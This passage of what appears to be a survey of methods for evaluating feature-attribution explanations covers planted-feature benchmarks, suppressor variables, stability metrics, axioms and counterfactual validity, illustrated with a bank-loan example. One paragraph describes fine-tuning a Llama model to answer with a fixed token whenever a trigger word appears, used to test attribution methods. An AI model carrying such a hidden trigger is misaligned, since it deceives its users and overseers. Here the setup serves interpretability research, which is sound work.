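The likely reason is that blurred maps remove pixels in solid blocks. On a set of bird photographs, the researchers removed half of each image at random. Accuracy after retraining was 71% when they removed scattered pixels, but 28% when they removed a single rectangle. A network can guess a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a whole missing head. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already found that smoothing its maps was enough to match two rival methods on ROAR. Hooker's group noticed that their two best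 methods seemed to remove whole objects, so some of those methods' advantage may also come from the shape of their maps.

ROAR is still a reasonable test of whether an attribution finds the information in a dataset, if the tester compares similarly smooth maps. This may be what matters to a scientist who wants to know which measurements predict a disease.

### Models with a known explanation

The tester can also choose a model whose workings are known instead of damaging one. The simplest choice is a transparent model, such as a weighted sum. Even then, the tester has to say what the attribution should be. As in the analysis by Picard's group, it could be a feature's weight or its weight multiplied by its value.

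Handcrafted networks allow more varied tests. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, set the weights of small networks by hand so that each carries out one kind of reasoning, much as software engineers test one function at a time. In one network, a feature can cancel the effect of another. The researchers compare this with a patient's normal temperature, which means little if the patient has just taken fever medicine. In another network, a yes-or-no feature determines how much weight a second feature gets. The expected attributions come from setting inputs to a baseline value, usually zero.

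Lee's group also trained ordinary networks on the same data. The table gives the average squared error of three methods (lower is better). Shapley sampling works like Baseline Shapley but tries only a random selection of orders.

| Behaviour | Network | Integrated Gradients | Shapley sampling | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Handcrafted | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Weighted sum | Trained | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
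| Cancellation | Handcrafted | 0.175 | 0.055 | 0.179 |
| Cancellation | Trained | 0.060 | 0.068 | 0.253 |
| Interaction | Handcrafted | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.099 |
| Interaction | Trained | 0.084 | 0.074 | 0.104 |

All three methods handle the weighted sum, but none is best on everything else. Some of the error on interactions may reflect a difference in convention, because Shapley methods divide a joint effect among the features that produce it and the expected answer may not.

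A known answer can also expose a programming mistake. DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activity on an input with its activity on a baseline input, had an average error of 62.9 on a network with features that should have received no attribution. Lee's group traced the error to a popular software library that applied a correction at the wrong step, and the error was zero once the correction was in the right place. A deletion score would have shown only that DeepLIFT did badly.

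### Synthetic data and the planted feature

Most known-answer tests use artificial data containing a planted pattern that a network learns. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) combines several such datasets on one platform. In the simplest, each image has a noisy background and contains either a T-shaped block near the top left or an L-shaped block near the bottom right, and the network has to identify the shape. Harder versions move and rotate the shapes, or make the label depend on a combination of two shapes. A more realistic dataset adds round or irregular artificial lesions to brain scans of healthy adults. In each case, the pixels of the planted pattern are the correct explanation. Clark's group report that popular methods often struggled to beat random baselines and that equally accurate networks with different designs received different explanations.

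Those results count against the methods only if the networks used all the planted pixels. Clark and colleagues recognise that a network might need only part of a pattern, and that an explanation highlighting just that part would be equally correct. Suppose a network recognises the T from two of its four squares, and a faithful map puts all its attribution there. To measure precision, the tester takes as many top-ranked pixels as the pattern has and calculates the share that lie in the pattern. In this case, precision could fall to about half. Importance mass accuracy, the share of all attribution that falls inside the pattern, would still be 1. The platform reports both, along with a measure of how far the attribution would have to move to match the pattern.

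A network might also use something outside the pattern. Lee's group trained networks to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, more than 90% of the attribution for a convolutional network fell inside the shape, compared with about 70% for a vision transformer. The researchers suggest that the transformer may have been free to attend to other patches. If it did, the explanation methods correctly marked the background, and the lower figure reflects how the transformer works.

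The problem is clearer in their test for language models. They fine-tuned a small Llama model to reply with one fixed token whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt, then scored how much of the attribution fell on that word. They also made a second version that responded to the trigger more reliably but was somewhat worse at other tasks. Removing one word at a time and recording the effect scored 0.078 on the first version and a perfect 1.000 on the second. Shapley sampling rose from 0.057 to 0.669. The explanation methods were the same both times, so most of the difference must come from how the two models responded to the planted word.

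High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the planted feature, unless nothing else in the data could produce that accuracy. Yona and Greenfeld relied on this condition when they designed their tasks. A more direct check is to change the feature and see whether the output changes with it, then change everything else and see whether the output stays the same.

Hesse and colleagues built such checks into FunnyBirds. They generated 50,500 images of 50 invented species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The training set included birds with missing parts, so the altered test images resemble the training data. A part's expected attribution is the fall in the network's output when the tester removes that part, so it depends on the trained network rather than on how the data was generated. The tester also removes background objects one at a time and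 counts how many barely affect the output. A low count would indicate that the network relies on the background.

In another FunnyBirds test, the answer does come from the recipe. Some subsets of parts are enough to identify a species, and the explanation should cover at least one such subset. If beak and tail are enough and the explanation includes beak and eyes, it covers half of that subset. The score uses the sufficient subset that the explanation covers best, so a network may rely on any of them. Hesse's group left out birds that the network misclassified, because it may not have learned the recipe for those. They applied their tests to 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods.

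Removing one part at a time assumes that parts contribute separately. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for the real network, and that their "ground truth" is a simplified approximation of it. When parts interact, faithfulness tests again give conflicting results, even with clean images.

### Features that help without being related to the target

Sometimes the tester knows exactly how a model works and researchers still disagree about the correct explanation. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give an example with a target Y and two features. The feature X₂ is noise unrelated to Y, and X₁ is Y − X₂. The best model simply adds the features, because the noise cancels:

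X₁ + X₂ = (Y − X₂) + X₂ = Y

If Y is 1 and X₂ is 5, then X₁ is −4 and the model correctly returns 1. X₂ has as much weight as X₁, although X₂ alone is useless for predicting Y. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. Haufe's group give the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model may need a patient's age to determine whether a reading is high.

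Gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals can all attribute importance to suppressors. Haufe and colleagues consider this a failure. They argue that most uses of an explanation require the statistical association property, meaning that a feature marked as important must be statistically related to the target. Without this property, a doctor might reject a sound model because it seems to rely on an irrelevant feature. An official who saw a high attribution for age in a lending model might suspect discrimination, even though the model could be using age only to remove its influence from another feature.

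The tests described so far don't detect the problem. Setting X₂ to zero in the example changes the output from 1 to −4, so a deletion test rates X₂ as important. Retraining without X₂ leaves the model with only a noisy X₁, and accuracy falls, so ROAR also rates X₂ as important. Haufe's group conclude that these tests share the limitations of the methods they are meant to judge.

But the tests are right about X₂ by the definition of faithfulness, because the model does depend on it. An engineer who dropped X₂ because an explanation gave it zero would break the model. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) defines importance as association with the target, but calls this definition tentative. EXACT, which Haufe co-wrote, uses that definition in its scoring, so attribution to the suppressors in its correlated backgrounds counts as an error. A method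 may therefore score low on EXACT because it describes the model badly or because it correctly reports the model's use of a suppressor. The score doesn't distinguish between these cases, which call for different remedies.

Haufe and colleagues propose that researchers first find out what the users of an explanation need to know and turn that into a formal problem. Only then would they develop a method, analyse it mathematically and test it on data with a known answer. They criticise the usual order, in which the algorithm comes first and in effect defines the problem it solves. Different needs would lead to different definitions of a correct explanation. Under one existing definition, a correct explanation is the smallest set of real-world changes that would alter a model's output, given a causal account of how the features affect one another. Because this definition is explicit, researchers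 were able to prove that finding such a set generally requires complete knowledge of the causes, which people rarely have.

Formal definitions would show whether a benchmark score measures the kind of explanation the engineer needs or the kind the official needs. They would not end the disagreement about suppressors, since the two would still need different explanations. How often the difference matters is unclear. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that various methods could not reject suppressors in simulated data, but says the effect in practice is hard to estimate and may vary between fields.

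### From built cases to deployed models

Lee and colleagues concede that results on handcrafted networks may not represent performance in the real world. Their own results differed between a handcrafted and a trained network, even though the data and task were the same and only the way the network arrived at its answers changed. Shapley sampling was much better than Integrated Gradients at cancellation in the handcrafted network, but the two were about equal in the trained one. The researchers think that cancellation in the handcrafted network drives the gradient to zero, so gradient methods assign no attribution to either feature, while a trained network spreads the behaviour over many units. On interactions, Integrated Gradients scored perfectly in the handcrafted network but slightly worse than Shapley sampling in the trained one.

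Some results are more stable. Lee's group tried five methods on the two trigger-word models, and the methods ranked in the same order on both, although the scores differed greatly. Hesse's group added real backgrounds and textured body parts to FunnyBirds, and their measurements hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore the additions. This is reassuring about visual detail, but less so about deployed classifiers, which often use the background.

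Haufe and colleagues regard benchmarks with a known answer as partial validation, most useful for ruling methods out. If a method can't explain a weighted sum, there is no reason to trust it on a deep network. The results in the table suggest some caution even in ruling methods out, because Integrated Gradients did badly on a hand-built cancellation but much better on one that a network had learned. A benchmark failure is most likely to carry over to a deployed model when the tester can identify the cause and show that the deployed model has the same structure.

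The tester can narrow the gap by building the test case from the real one, as *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* recommends for each field of application. Alice's bank could keep its past applications, replace the record of who defaulted with a rule based only on income, and train a model of the same design on the new data. It could confirm by swapping features that the new model responds only to income. If the bank's explanation method then gave credit score a large share, perhaps because credit score and income are usually correlated, the bank would have good reason to doubt Alice's notice. If the method passed, it could still be wrong about the deployed model, which combines four features in ways that the income rule never required.

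## Stability, consistency and formal axioms

Faithfulness tests compare an explanation with the model. A tester can also compare a method's explanations for two similar applicants, two runs on the same applicant, or two possible outputs. Other properties follow from a method's formula, so a proof can establish them for every input.

### Measuring stability

Suppose Beth and Carla apply to Alice's bank with the same credit score, education and age as Alice but slightly higher incomes. Income is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the last four columns are attributions.

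| Applicant | Income | Predicted risk | Credit score | Income | Education | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.50 | 0.62 | +0.20 | +0.09 | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| Beth | 0.51 | 0.61 | +0.16 | +0.12 | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| Carla | 0.55 | 0.60 | +0.12 | +0.15 | +0.01 | −0.03 |

The model treats the three almost alike, yet Alice's notice would list credit score first and Carla's would list income first. We measure the difference between two attributions by ‖v‖, where v is one attribution minus the other and ‖v‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in v. Alice's attribution differs from Beth's by √(0.04² + 0.03²) = 0.05 and from Carla's by √(0.08² + 0.06²) = 0.10.

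Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, use the largest such change among all inputs x′ within a distance r of x, which they call max-sensitivity:

max ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖

With r = 0.05 and only these two neighbours, it is 0.10. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, had earlier divided each change by the distance between the inputs, which gives the local Lipschitz estimate:

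max ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

Beth's ratio is 0.05 / 0.01 = 5 and Carla's is 0.10 / 0.05 = 2, so the estimate is the larger ratio, 5. Lower is better on both measures. Carla's result determines the first measure, and Beth's determines the second.

A value of 5 means little by itself, and it would be far smaller if the tester measured income in dollars. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think no single value is ideal and use the estimate only to compare methods. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, make methods with different scales easier to compare by using relative changes. Their relative input stability is

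max ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / ‖(x − x′) / x‖

where the inner divisions are feature by feature. Between Alice and Beth, the attribution for credit score changes by 20% and the one for income by 33%, which combine to 0.39. Beth's income is 2% higher, so the ratio is 0.39 / 0.02, or about 19. Carla's is about 8.

Two variants change only the denominator. Relative output stability divides by the absolute change in the model's raw score, which for Alice's bank is the log-odds of default. The log-odds fall by 0.042 for Beth and 0.084 for Carla, and both ratios are about 9.2. Relative representation stability divides by the relative change in the network's internal activity. If that activity differed by 40% between Alice and Beth, the ratio would be about 1, and the change in explanation would look proportionate.

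Agarwal and colleagues compare only neighbours that the model puts in the same class. This condition is loose, since the bank would refuse both Alice at 0.62 and someone at 0.51, but dividing by the change in output allows for such differences. However, relative changes can give too much weight to small attributions. If Alice's attribution for education rose from 0.01 to 0.02, it would count as a 100% change, five times the 20% change when her attribution for credit score falls from 0.20 to 0.16.

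Real inputs have countless neighbours, so the tester has to search for the worst one and can only find a lower bound on the true maximum. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 evaluations per search for most methods but 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. LIME was still especially unstable on handwritten digits, even though a shorter search can only make a method look more stable. They also found a nearly invisible change to a photograph of a bull mastiff that changed the classifier's probability of about 0.73 by only 0.0001 but produced a very different saliency map.

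A maximum can depend on a few isolated points. Subhash and colleagues describe averaging the change over random neighbours instead, and this average is also easier to estimate. For Beth and Carla, it is 0.075. The average suits ordinary use, but a hospital worried about tampering needs the maximum, because an attacker could look for an alteration that moves a heatmap away from a tumour without changing the diagnosis.

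For some methods, a proof can replace the search. The 2021 paper *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* proves that the Lipschitz ratio for SmoothGrad, and for a variant of LIME, is at most the model's largest gradient divided by 2σ, where σ is the amount of noise the method adds, so doubling the noise halves the limit. The paper assumes the same noise level throughout.

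### Stable but useless, unstable but right

Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant explanation always has a sensitivity of zero, the lowest possible. If the bank sent Alice's attribution to every refused applicant, an applicant with excellent credit and no income would still be told that credit score was the main reason.

The opposite mistake is to penalise a method for following the model. Suppose a model adds 0.15 to the predicted risk of anyone who earns less than $40,000. Two applicants who earn $39,990 and $40,010 are close neighbours, but a faithful attribution should give income a much larger share of the first applicant's risk.

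An explanation can correctly change even when the output doesn't. Suppose the risk is the larger of a credit penalty and an income penalty. One applicant has a credit penalty of 0.62 and an income penalty of 0.61, and another has the reverse. Both have a risk of 0.62, but a gradient explanation attributes it entirely to credit for the first applicant and entirely to income for the second. Baseline Shapley, with both penalties zero for the reference applicant, barely changes. It assigns 0.315 to credit and 0.305 to income for the first applicant, and the reverse for the second. Both explanations are correct, because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in the penalties and Baseline Shapley divides the whole 0.62 between them.

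Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that the purpose of an explanation determines whether it should be stable when the model isn't. Someone debugging an image classifier needs to see every influence, including background noise that matters for only some pictures. For someone who wants to understand the subject the model was trained on, they think the explanation may need to be more stable than the model. Such an explanation would leave out things the model uses, so it would be somewhat less faithful to the model.

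A stability score therefore needs to be read alongside a faithfulness score and a measure of how much the model's output changed between the same inputs. Yeh and colleagues prove that if an explanation changes much faster than the model's output, its infidelity must be high somewhere nearby. They also show that moderate smoothing can improve both stability and faithfulness. On handwritten digits, replacing plain gradients with SmoothGrad lowered max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. Unlimited smoothing would produce the constant explanation, so testers have to check both scores.

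### Consistency over repeated runs

Randomness in a method can spoil a stability test, so the tester should measure consistency first. If two runs of LIME on Alice's application differ by 0.05, a difference of 0.05 between Alice's and Beth's explanations is no evidence of instability.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, run a method many times on one input to test how much of the resulting feature ranking can be trusted. They call this stability, but this report calls it consistency. For each feature, they draw a curve of its attributions over the runs. The distance between two features is 1 minus the fraction of their curves' total combined area that the curves share, so a distance of 1 means the curves never overlap. The ranking is k-stable if k is the largest number of top features for which every pair is at least a chosen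 distance apart.

Suppose Alice's attributions follow a bell curve across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The distance between credit score and income is then 0.84, and between income and education it is 0.73. With a threshold of 0.8, k is 2, so the bank could trust the order of the first two reasons but not the position of the third.

Conti and colleagues tried LIME, SHAP, DiCE (a counterfactual method that can also score features) and random attributions on four tabular datasets, with 50 inputs per dataset and 50 runs per input. For a random forest, SHAP's k was at least as high as LIME's on every input in two datasets, and on 74% and 96% of inputs in the other two. In the first two of these datasets, SHAP used so many samples that its attributions hardly varied. On one dataset, random attributions did at least as well as DiCE for 82% of inputs.

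A low k doesn't always indicate a noisy method, because two features may really be about equally important. A high k doesn't show that a method is faithful either, because a tester can make LIME perfectly consistent by fixing its random seed, which hides the variation without making any single explanation more accurate.

### Explaining a different class

An explanation should also depend on which output it explains. This property is called target sensitivity, and it is a form of contrastivity. If a photograph shows a dog and a cat, the tester can generate one map for the model's "dog" score and another for its "cat" score, then compare them. A method that returns nearly the same map for both has probably outlined whatever is in the picture.

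The result depends on which classes are compared. A model's scores for two breeds of dog may depend on many of the same pixels, so similar maps for the two breeds could be right. With only two classes, the signs of the attributions also matter. Alice's probability of repaying is 1 minus her probability of default, so every attribution changes sign: −0.20 for credit score, −0.09 for income, −0.01 for education and +0.03 for age. A tester who discards the signs would see two identical explanations and fail a correct method. A method can also pass by returning noise, as it can in tests that randomise a model's weights.

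### Proving an axiom and checking it

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) turned to axioms because they found that experiments could not separate errors caused by the altered inputs, the model and the explanation method. Three of the axioms they discuss are now standard.

| Axiom | Requirement | Holds for | Fails for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Attributions add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline | Integrated Gradients, Baseline Shapley | Gradients |
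| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output gets zero | Integrated Gradients, Baseline Shapley | Some versions of SHAP |
| Implementation invariance | Models with equal outputs on every input get equal attributions | Gradients, Integrated Gradients, methods that use only outputs | DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation |

The versions of SHAP that fail the dummy axiom replace missing features with values typical of people who share the remaining ones. If education is correlated with income, knowing Alice's education changes the expected output even when the model ignores education, so education receives part of the attribution. The last method in the table passes the output score back through a network one layer at a time.

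Completeness for Integrated Gradients has a short proof. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and gives feature i

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

This is the part of the change in output that comes from moving feature i. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the parts add up to f(x) − f(x′), provided f is continuous and is differentiable almost everywhere.

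Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the difference between Integrated Gradients and plain gradients with f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. Moving from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2 raises the output by 1. The gradient at 2 is zero, so a gradient explanation assigns the only feature a score of 0. Integrated Gradients multiplies the change in input, 2, by the average gradient along the path, ½, and assigns the feature a score of 1.

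Software approximates the integral by adding up slopes at separate points, so the computed attributions miss the total slightly even though the axiom holds for the formula. In this example, 5 points give 0.80, 25 give 0.96 and 101 give 0.99. Sundararajan and colleagues usually got within 5% with 20 to 300 points, and they advise developers to check the sum and add points if it is off. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which describes a variant that follows causal links between features, also reports an error inversely proportional to the number of points in a test on 100 artificial features.

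Such checks can show that a method violates an axiom but can't prove that it satisfies one, because an axiom covers every model and every input. For example, a method that multiplies the gradient by the distance from the baseline gives exactly the right total for f above at every input between 0 and 1, so a million samples from that range would reveal no error. At x = 2, it gives 0 instead of 1, so it violates completeness. Before concluding from a failed check that a method violates an axiom, the tester has to rule out approximation error and faulty code, such as the library bug that Lee's group found in DeepLIFT.

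The axioms also don't determine a single correct attribution. Suppose a function returns the smaller of two features, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to the first feature, while Shapley's method attributes ½ to each. Both methods satisfy all three axioms, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between them somewhat subjective.

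Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, object that the axioms are too restrictive. They prove that completeness, the dummy axiom and linearity together force a method close to gradient times input when the model is nearly linear. The bound is loose for sharply curved models, so it constrains attributions for deep networks much less. They keep only linearity, which requires the attributions for a weighted sum of models to be the same weighted sum of the models' attributions. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) drops linearity too. Its method learns scores that matter only relative to one another, so adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing but their sum, and completeness, which constrains that sum, would be meaningless for a pure ranking.

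### Should equal outputs mean equal explanations?

Suppose two lenders refuse anyone with a low credit score or a low income. One lender's program checks credit score first and the other's checks income first, and each stops if the first value it checks is low. The programs make the same decision about every applicant. Alice's credit score and income are both low, so the first program never checks her income and the second never checks her credit score.

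Implementation invariance requires two models that compute the same function to get the same explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attribution means assigning credit for an output to the inputs, and that this definition doesn't involve the implementation. Training can also reach the same function with different parameters by chance, and they think an explanation shouldn't depend on which parameters it reached. Methods that use only a model's outputs satisfy the axiom automatically, as *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) notes.

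Dembinsky's group thinks the explanations may rightly differ because the models work differently. American lending rules give this view some support, since a lender's reasons must describe the factors it actually considered, and the first program didn't consider Alice's income. But even a single network may not have a unique explanation of how it computes its output. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, tested two candidate algorithms, and found perfect implementations of both inside it.

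The dispute is largely about what the explanation is meant to describe. If it describes how outputs depend on inputs, it must be the same for both lenders, so invariance is a reasonable requirement for Baseline Shapley. Invariance would be a fault in a method meant to trace a network's internal steps, because those steps can differ between the two lenders.

Testing the axiom requires two models known to give the same output for every input. Nauta and colleagues report that one group instead compared explanations of networks trained from different random starting points. Such networks seldom agree on every input, so different explanations would not refute the axiom.

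Models that are only about equally accurate raise a harder problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. A stable ranking stays the same from one equally good model to another, and a complete ranking decides between every pair of features. If one model relies more on income and another more on credit score, a faithful ranking has to differ between them, so it can't be stable. The paper's solution is to average over many models, but the average describes the group rather than the model that refused Alice.

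### What complete and linear attributions can't tell a user

Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and Alice earns $40,000. Here are two models it might be using:

| Income | Risk under model A | Risk under model B |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 (Alice) | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| $45,000 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| $60,000 (reference) | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Any complete method attributes +0.27 to income in both cases, because it must account for the difference between 0.62 and 0.35. Yet a $5,000 raise would help Alice under model A and hurt her under model B. The attribution is correct, but she can't use it to predict which will happen.

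Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version. A user sees only the attribution and has to decide between two ways the model might behave near the input, such as rising or falling with income. Specificity is the user's worst-case chance of being right when the first is true, and sensitivity is the same for the second. For any complete and linear method,

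specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip, with 0.5 for each, already reaches this limit. Linearity has a narrower meaning here. If the model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. This extends the income example to models with many features.

The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but weighted sums don't. A guarantee that risk never rises with income would rule out model B, and Alice's positive attribution would then be informative.

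The theorem concerns the worst case, so explanation methods might do better on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They used the explanations to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all, within 10% of the feature's range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

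Their remedy is to test the model directly by running it on changed inputs. Alice's bank could run her application with several higher incomes and compare the outputs. This takes many runs when there are many features. For ten features, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% change in output more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, if the output can't change too steeply.

Sarpong and Commey describe the result as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements together, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients do satisfy both axioms, and the theorem is about what a user can infer from them. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) accepts the theorem but finds it unsurprising that attributions fail on complicated models. It proves that they also fail on simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes attributing outputs to groups instead. It also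 complains that Bilodeau's group offers no way forward, which overlooks the direct queries. Its contrast between complicated models and simple functions is weaker than it sounds, because the theorem needs a rich class of possible models, but the models on which the user's inferences fail can be as simple as model B.

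## Tests for surrogate models, counterfactuals, concepts and text

Before testing an attribution, the tester has to decide what its scores predict about the model's behavior. That decision is often easier with other forms of explanation, because a surrogate produces outputs to compare with the model's, and a counterfactual specifies the input to try.

| Form | Claim about the model | Direct test |
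|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | It gives these outputs for these inputs | Run the surrogate and the model, and compare |
| Rule | It gives this output whenever these conditions hold | Run it on inputs that meet the conditions |
| Counterfactual | It would give a different output for this changed input | Run it on the changed input |
| Description of a neuron or learned feature | This part responds to one thing, or promotes another in the output | Predict the part's activity from the description, or change the activity and watch the output |
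| Text | These were the reasons for the output | Change a factor and compare output with stated reasons, or predict other outputs from the text |

### Surrogates and agreement of outputs

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, define the fidelity of a surrogate E to a model B as

fidelity = 1 − average of ℓ(E(x), B(x))

where the average is over the inputs x that the model normally receives. If ℓ is 0 when the two outputs match and 1 when they differ, fidelity is the share of inputs on which they agree.

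Suppose a bank's model refuses everyone with a low credit score, and a surrogate refuses everyone with a low income. Of 100 past applicants, 48 are low on both, 48 are high on both, and 4 are low on only one. The surrogate's fidelity is 96%, even though it uses a different feature from the model. Shuffling only the incomes among the applicants exposes this difference, because the two features are no longer correlated and the expected agreement falls to 50%.

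Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that even a surrogate with perfect fidelity can mislead. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, then a surrogate that used previous jail terms and failures to appear in court but not race or gender. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model when they saw the surrogate than when they saw the model's own rules. The surrogate could still match the model closely because other features were strongly correlated with race and gender. Changing only a defendant's recorded race could expose the omission, because the model's output might change while the surrogate's would not.

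Fidelity also needs a reference point. If the bank approves 90 of 100 applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone has a fidelity of 90%. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, therefore compares the surrogate with a simple reference predictor:

D = average of (predictor's probability − model's probability)²  
skill = 1 − D(surrogate) / D(reference)

A skill of 1 means perfect agreement with the model, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than the reference.

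Burger trained a small neural network on artificial data with two features and picked 50 inputs for which the network's output was close to the decision threshold. For each input, Burger fitted a surrogate to 3,000 random points around it and scored the surrogate on 4,500 new ones. The average disagreement D was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the input. With a constant prediction as the reference, skill was 0.74 overall and 0.26 close to the input. The poor fit close to the input had little effect on the overall score because, with two features and this spread of points, only about 4% of the points fall in the innermost region. Inputs near the threshold are probably a hard case, since the network's output can change quickly around them.

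The random points may also be impossible. With census data, two common ways of generating them broke physical constraints about 73% of the time, for example by giving someone a negative capital gain. In another experiment on 250 census records, changing how LIME drew its points altered the surrogate's weights without a comparable change in fidelity. Alice can therefore get different explanations from two surrogates that follow the model about equally well.

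Fidelity to a model is also different from accuracy about the world. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found that surrogates could follow a neural network closely yet lose its predictive advantage over simpler models. Some even predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. Such surrogates can still be useful if the aim is to describe the network, but their high fidelity doesn't guarantee that they have captured what the network learned about the subject.

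### Soundness and completeness

Singh, Cyras and colleagues (2025), in *Correct Explanations and How to Define Them*, separate two requirements that a single fidelity score can conflate. Explanations are sound if the model behaves as they describe, and complete if the model's output on every input has an explanation. This sense of completeness differs from the axiom of the same name, which specifies what attributions must sum to. They define both properties for feature importance, counterfactuals and rules, with at least one metric for each pairing of property and explanation type.

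In a simple version for rules, soundness is the share of covered cases that a rule gets right, and completeness is the share of all cases that it covers. Suppose an explanation consists of one rule, "refuse if credit score is below 600 and income is below $40,000". It covers 30 of 100 applicants, and the bank's model refuses 27 of them. The rule is right for 90% of the applicants it covers, but the other 70 have no explanation. Adding conditions might make the rule more accurate but leave even more applicants without an explanation. For counterfactuals, soundness would mean that the changed inputs alter the decision, and completeness would mean that the method finds a counterfactual for every refused applicant.

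DFKI describes another test for rules, in which the tester breaks a rule's conditions and counts how often the model's output changes. This tests a stronger claim than the rule itself. If Alice's credit score rises above 600 and the bank still refuses her, the rule may still be correct, because the bank could have a second reason to refuse. The test is fair only if the explanation presents the conditions as what made the difference.

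Soundness and completeness, as Singh's group defines them, concern only how outputs depend on inputs. The income surrogate would score well on both for the bank's past applicants, although it uses the wrong feature. Testing it on altered applications would reveal the error, but even a surrogate that agreed with the model on every possible input would not show the model's internal steps.

### Counterfactuals: does the output flip?

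A counterfactual is valid if the model's decision for the changed input x′ differs from its decision for x. If the explanation promises a particular outcome, the model must produce that outcome. DFKI reports that most authors score a method by the share of its counterfactuals that pass. For Alice, the swaps from earlier give:

| Features set to the reference applicant's values | Predicted risk | Decision | Valid? |
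|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.55 | Refuse | No |
| Credit score | 0.44 | Approve | Yes |
| Income and credit score | 0.33 | Approve | Yes |

Many counterfactual methods run the model during their search and keep only changes that flip the decision. Every answer they return is valid by construction, so validity scores can't rank these methods.

A pass shows that the reference applicant's credit score would have been enough for approval, but not that Alice needs that score, because another change might also work. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) treats necessary and sufficient reasons as two fundamental forms of counterfactual explanation and divides them into five types. A tester should therefore check which claim a method makes before choosing a test.

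The plain validity test also doesn't distinguish between a risk of 0.49 and a risk of 0.33, because both pass. Some researchers therefore also record the model's confidence in the new outcome. *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines* (2026) illustrates why with a cancer patient aged 56 who has nine affected lymph nodes. The model predicts by combining votes from simple rules that can vary from one run to the next. One rule supports survival beyond five years if the patient is at most 73 and has at most four affected nodes. Two counterfactuals, made with confidence targets of 0.50 and 0.85, satisfied this rule. When the rule became stricter, the 0.50 counterfactual no longer satisfied it.

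A similar check applies when data are missing. If the bank doesn't know Alice's education, its advice should hold whatever her education turns out to be. *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026) calls this recourse validity.

### Distance, number of changes and action

Researchers also prefer counterfactuals that are close to the original input and change few features. They can measure both without running the model. A common distance is

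d(x, x′) = Σ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / sᵢ

where sᵢ is the typical spread of feature i. Suppose Alice's credit score would have to rise by 80 points and her income by $10,000, and the spreads are 80 points and $20,000. The credit-only counterfactual has a distance of 1.0 and changes one feature. The counterfactual that changes both has a distance of 1.5 but leaves a bigger margin below the bank's limit. The distance formula can't decide whether that margin is worth the extra change. Without the division by sᵢ, the result would depend almost entirely on the income, because it is in dollars.

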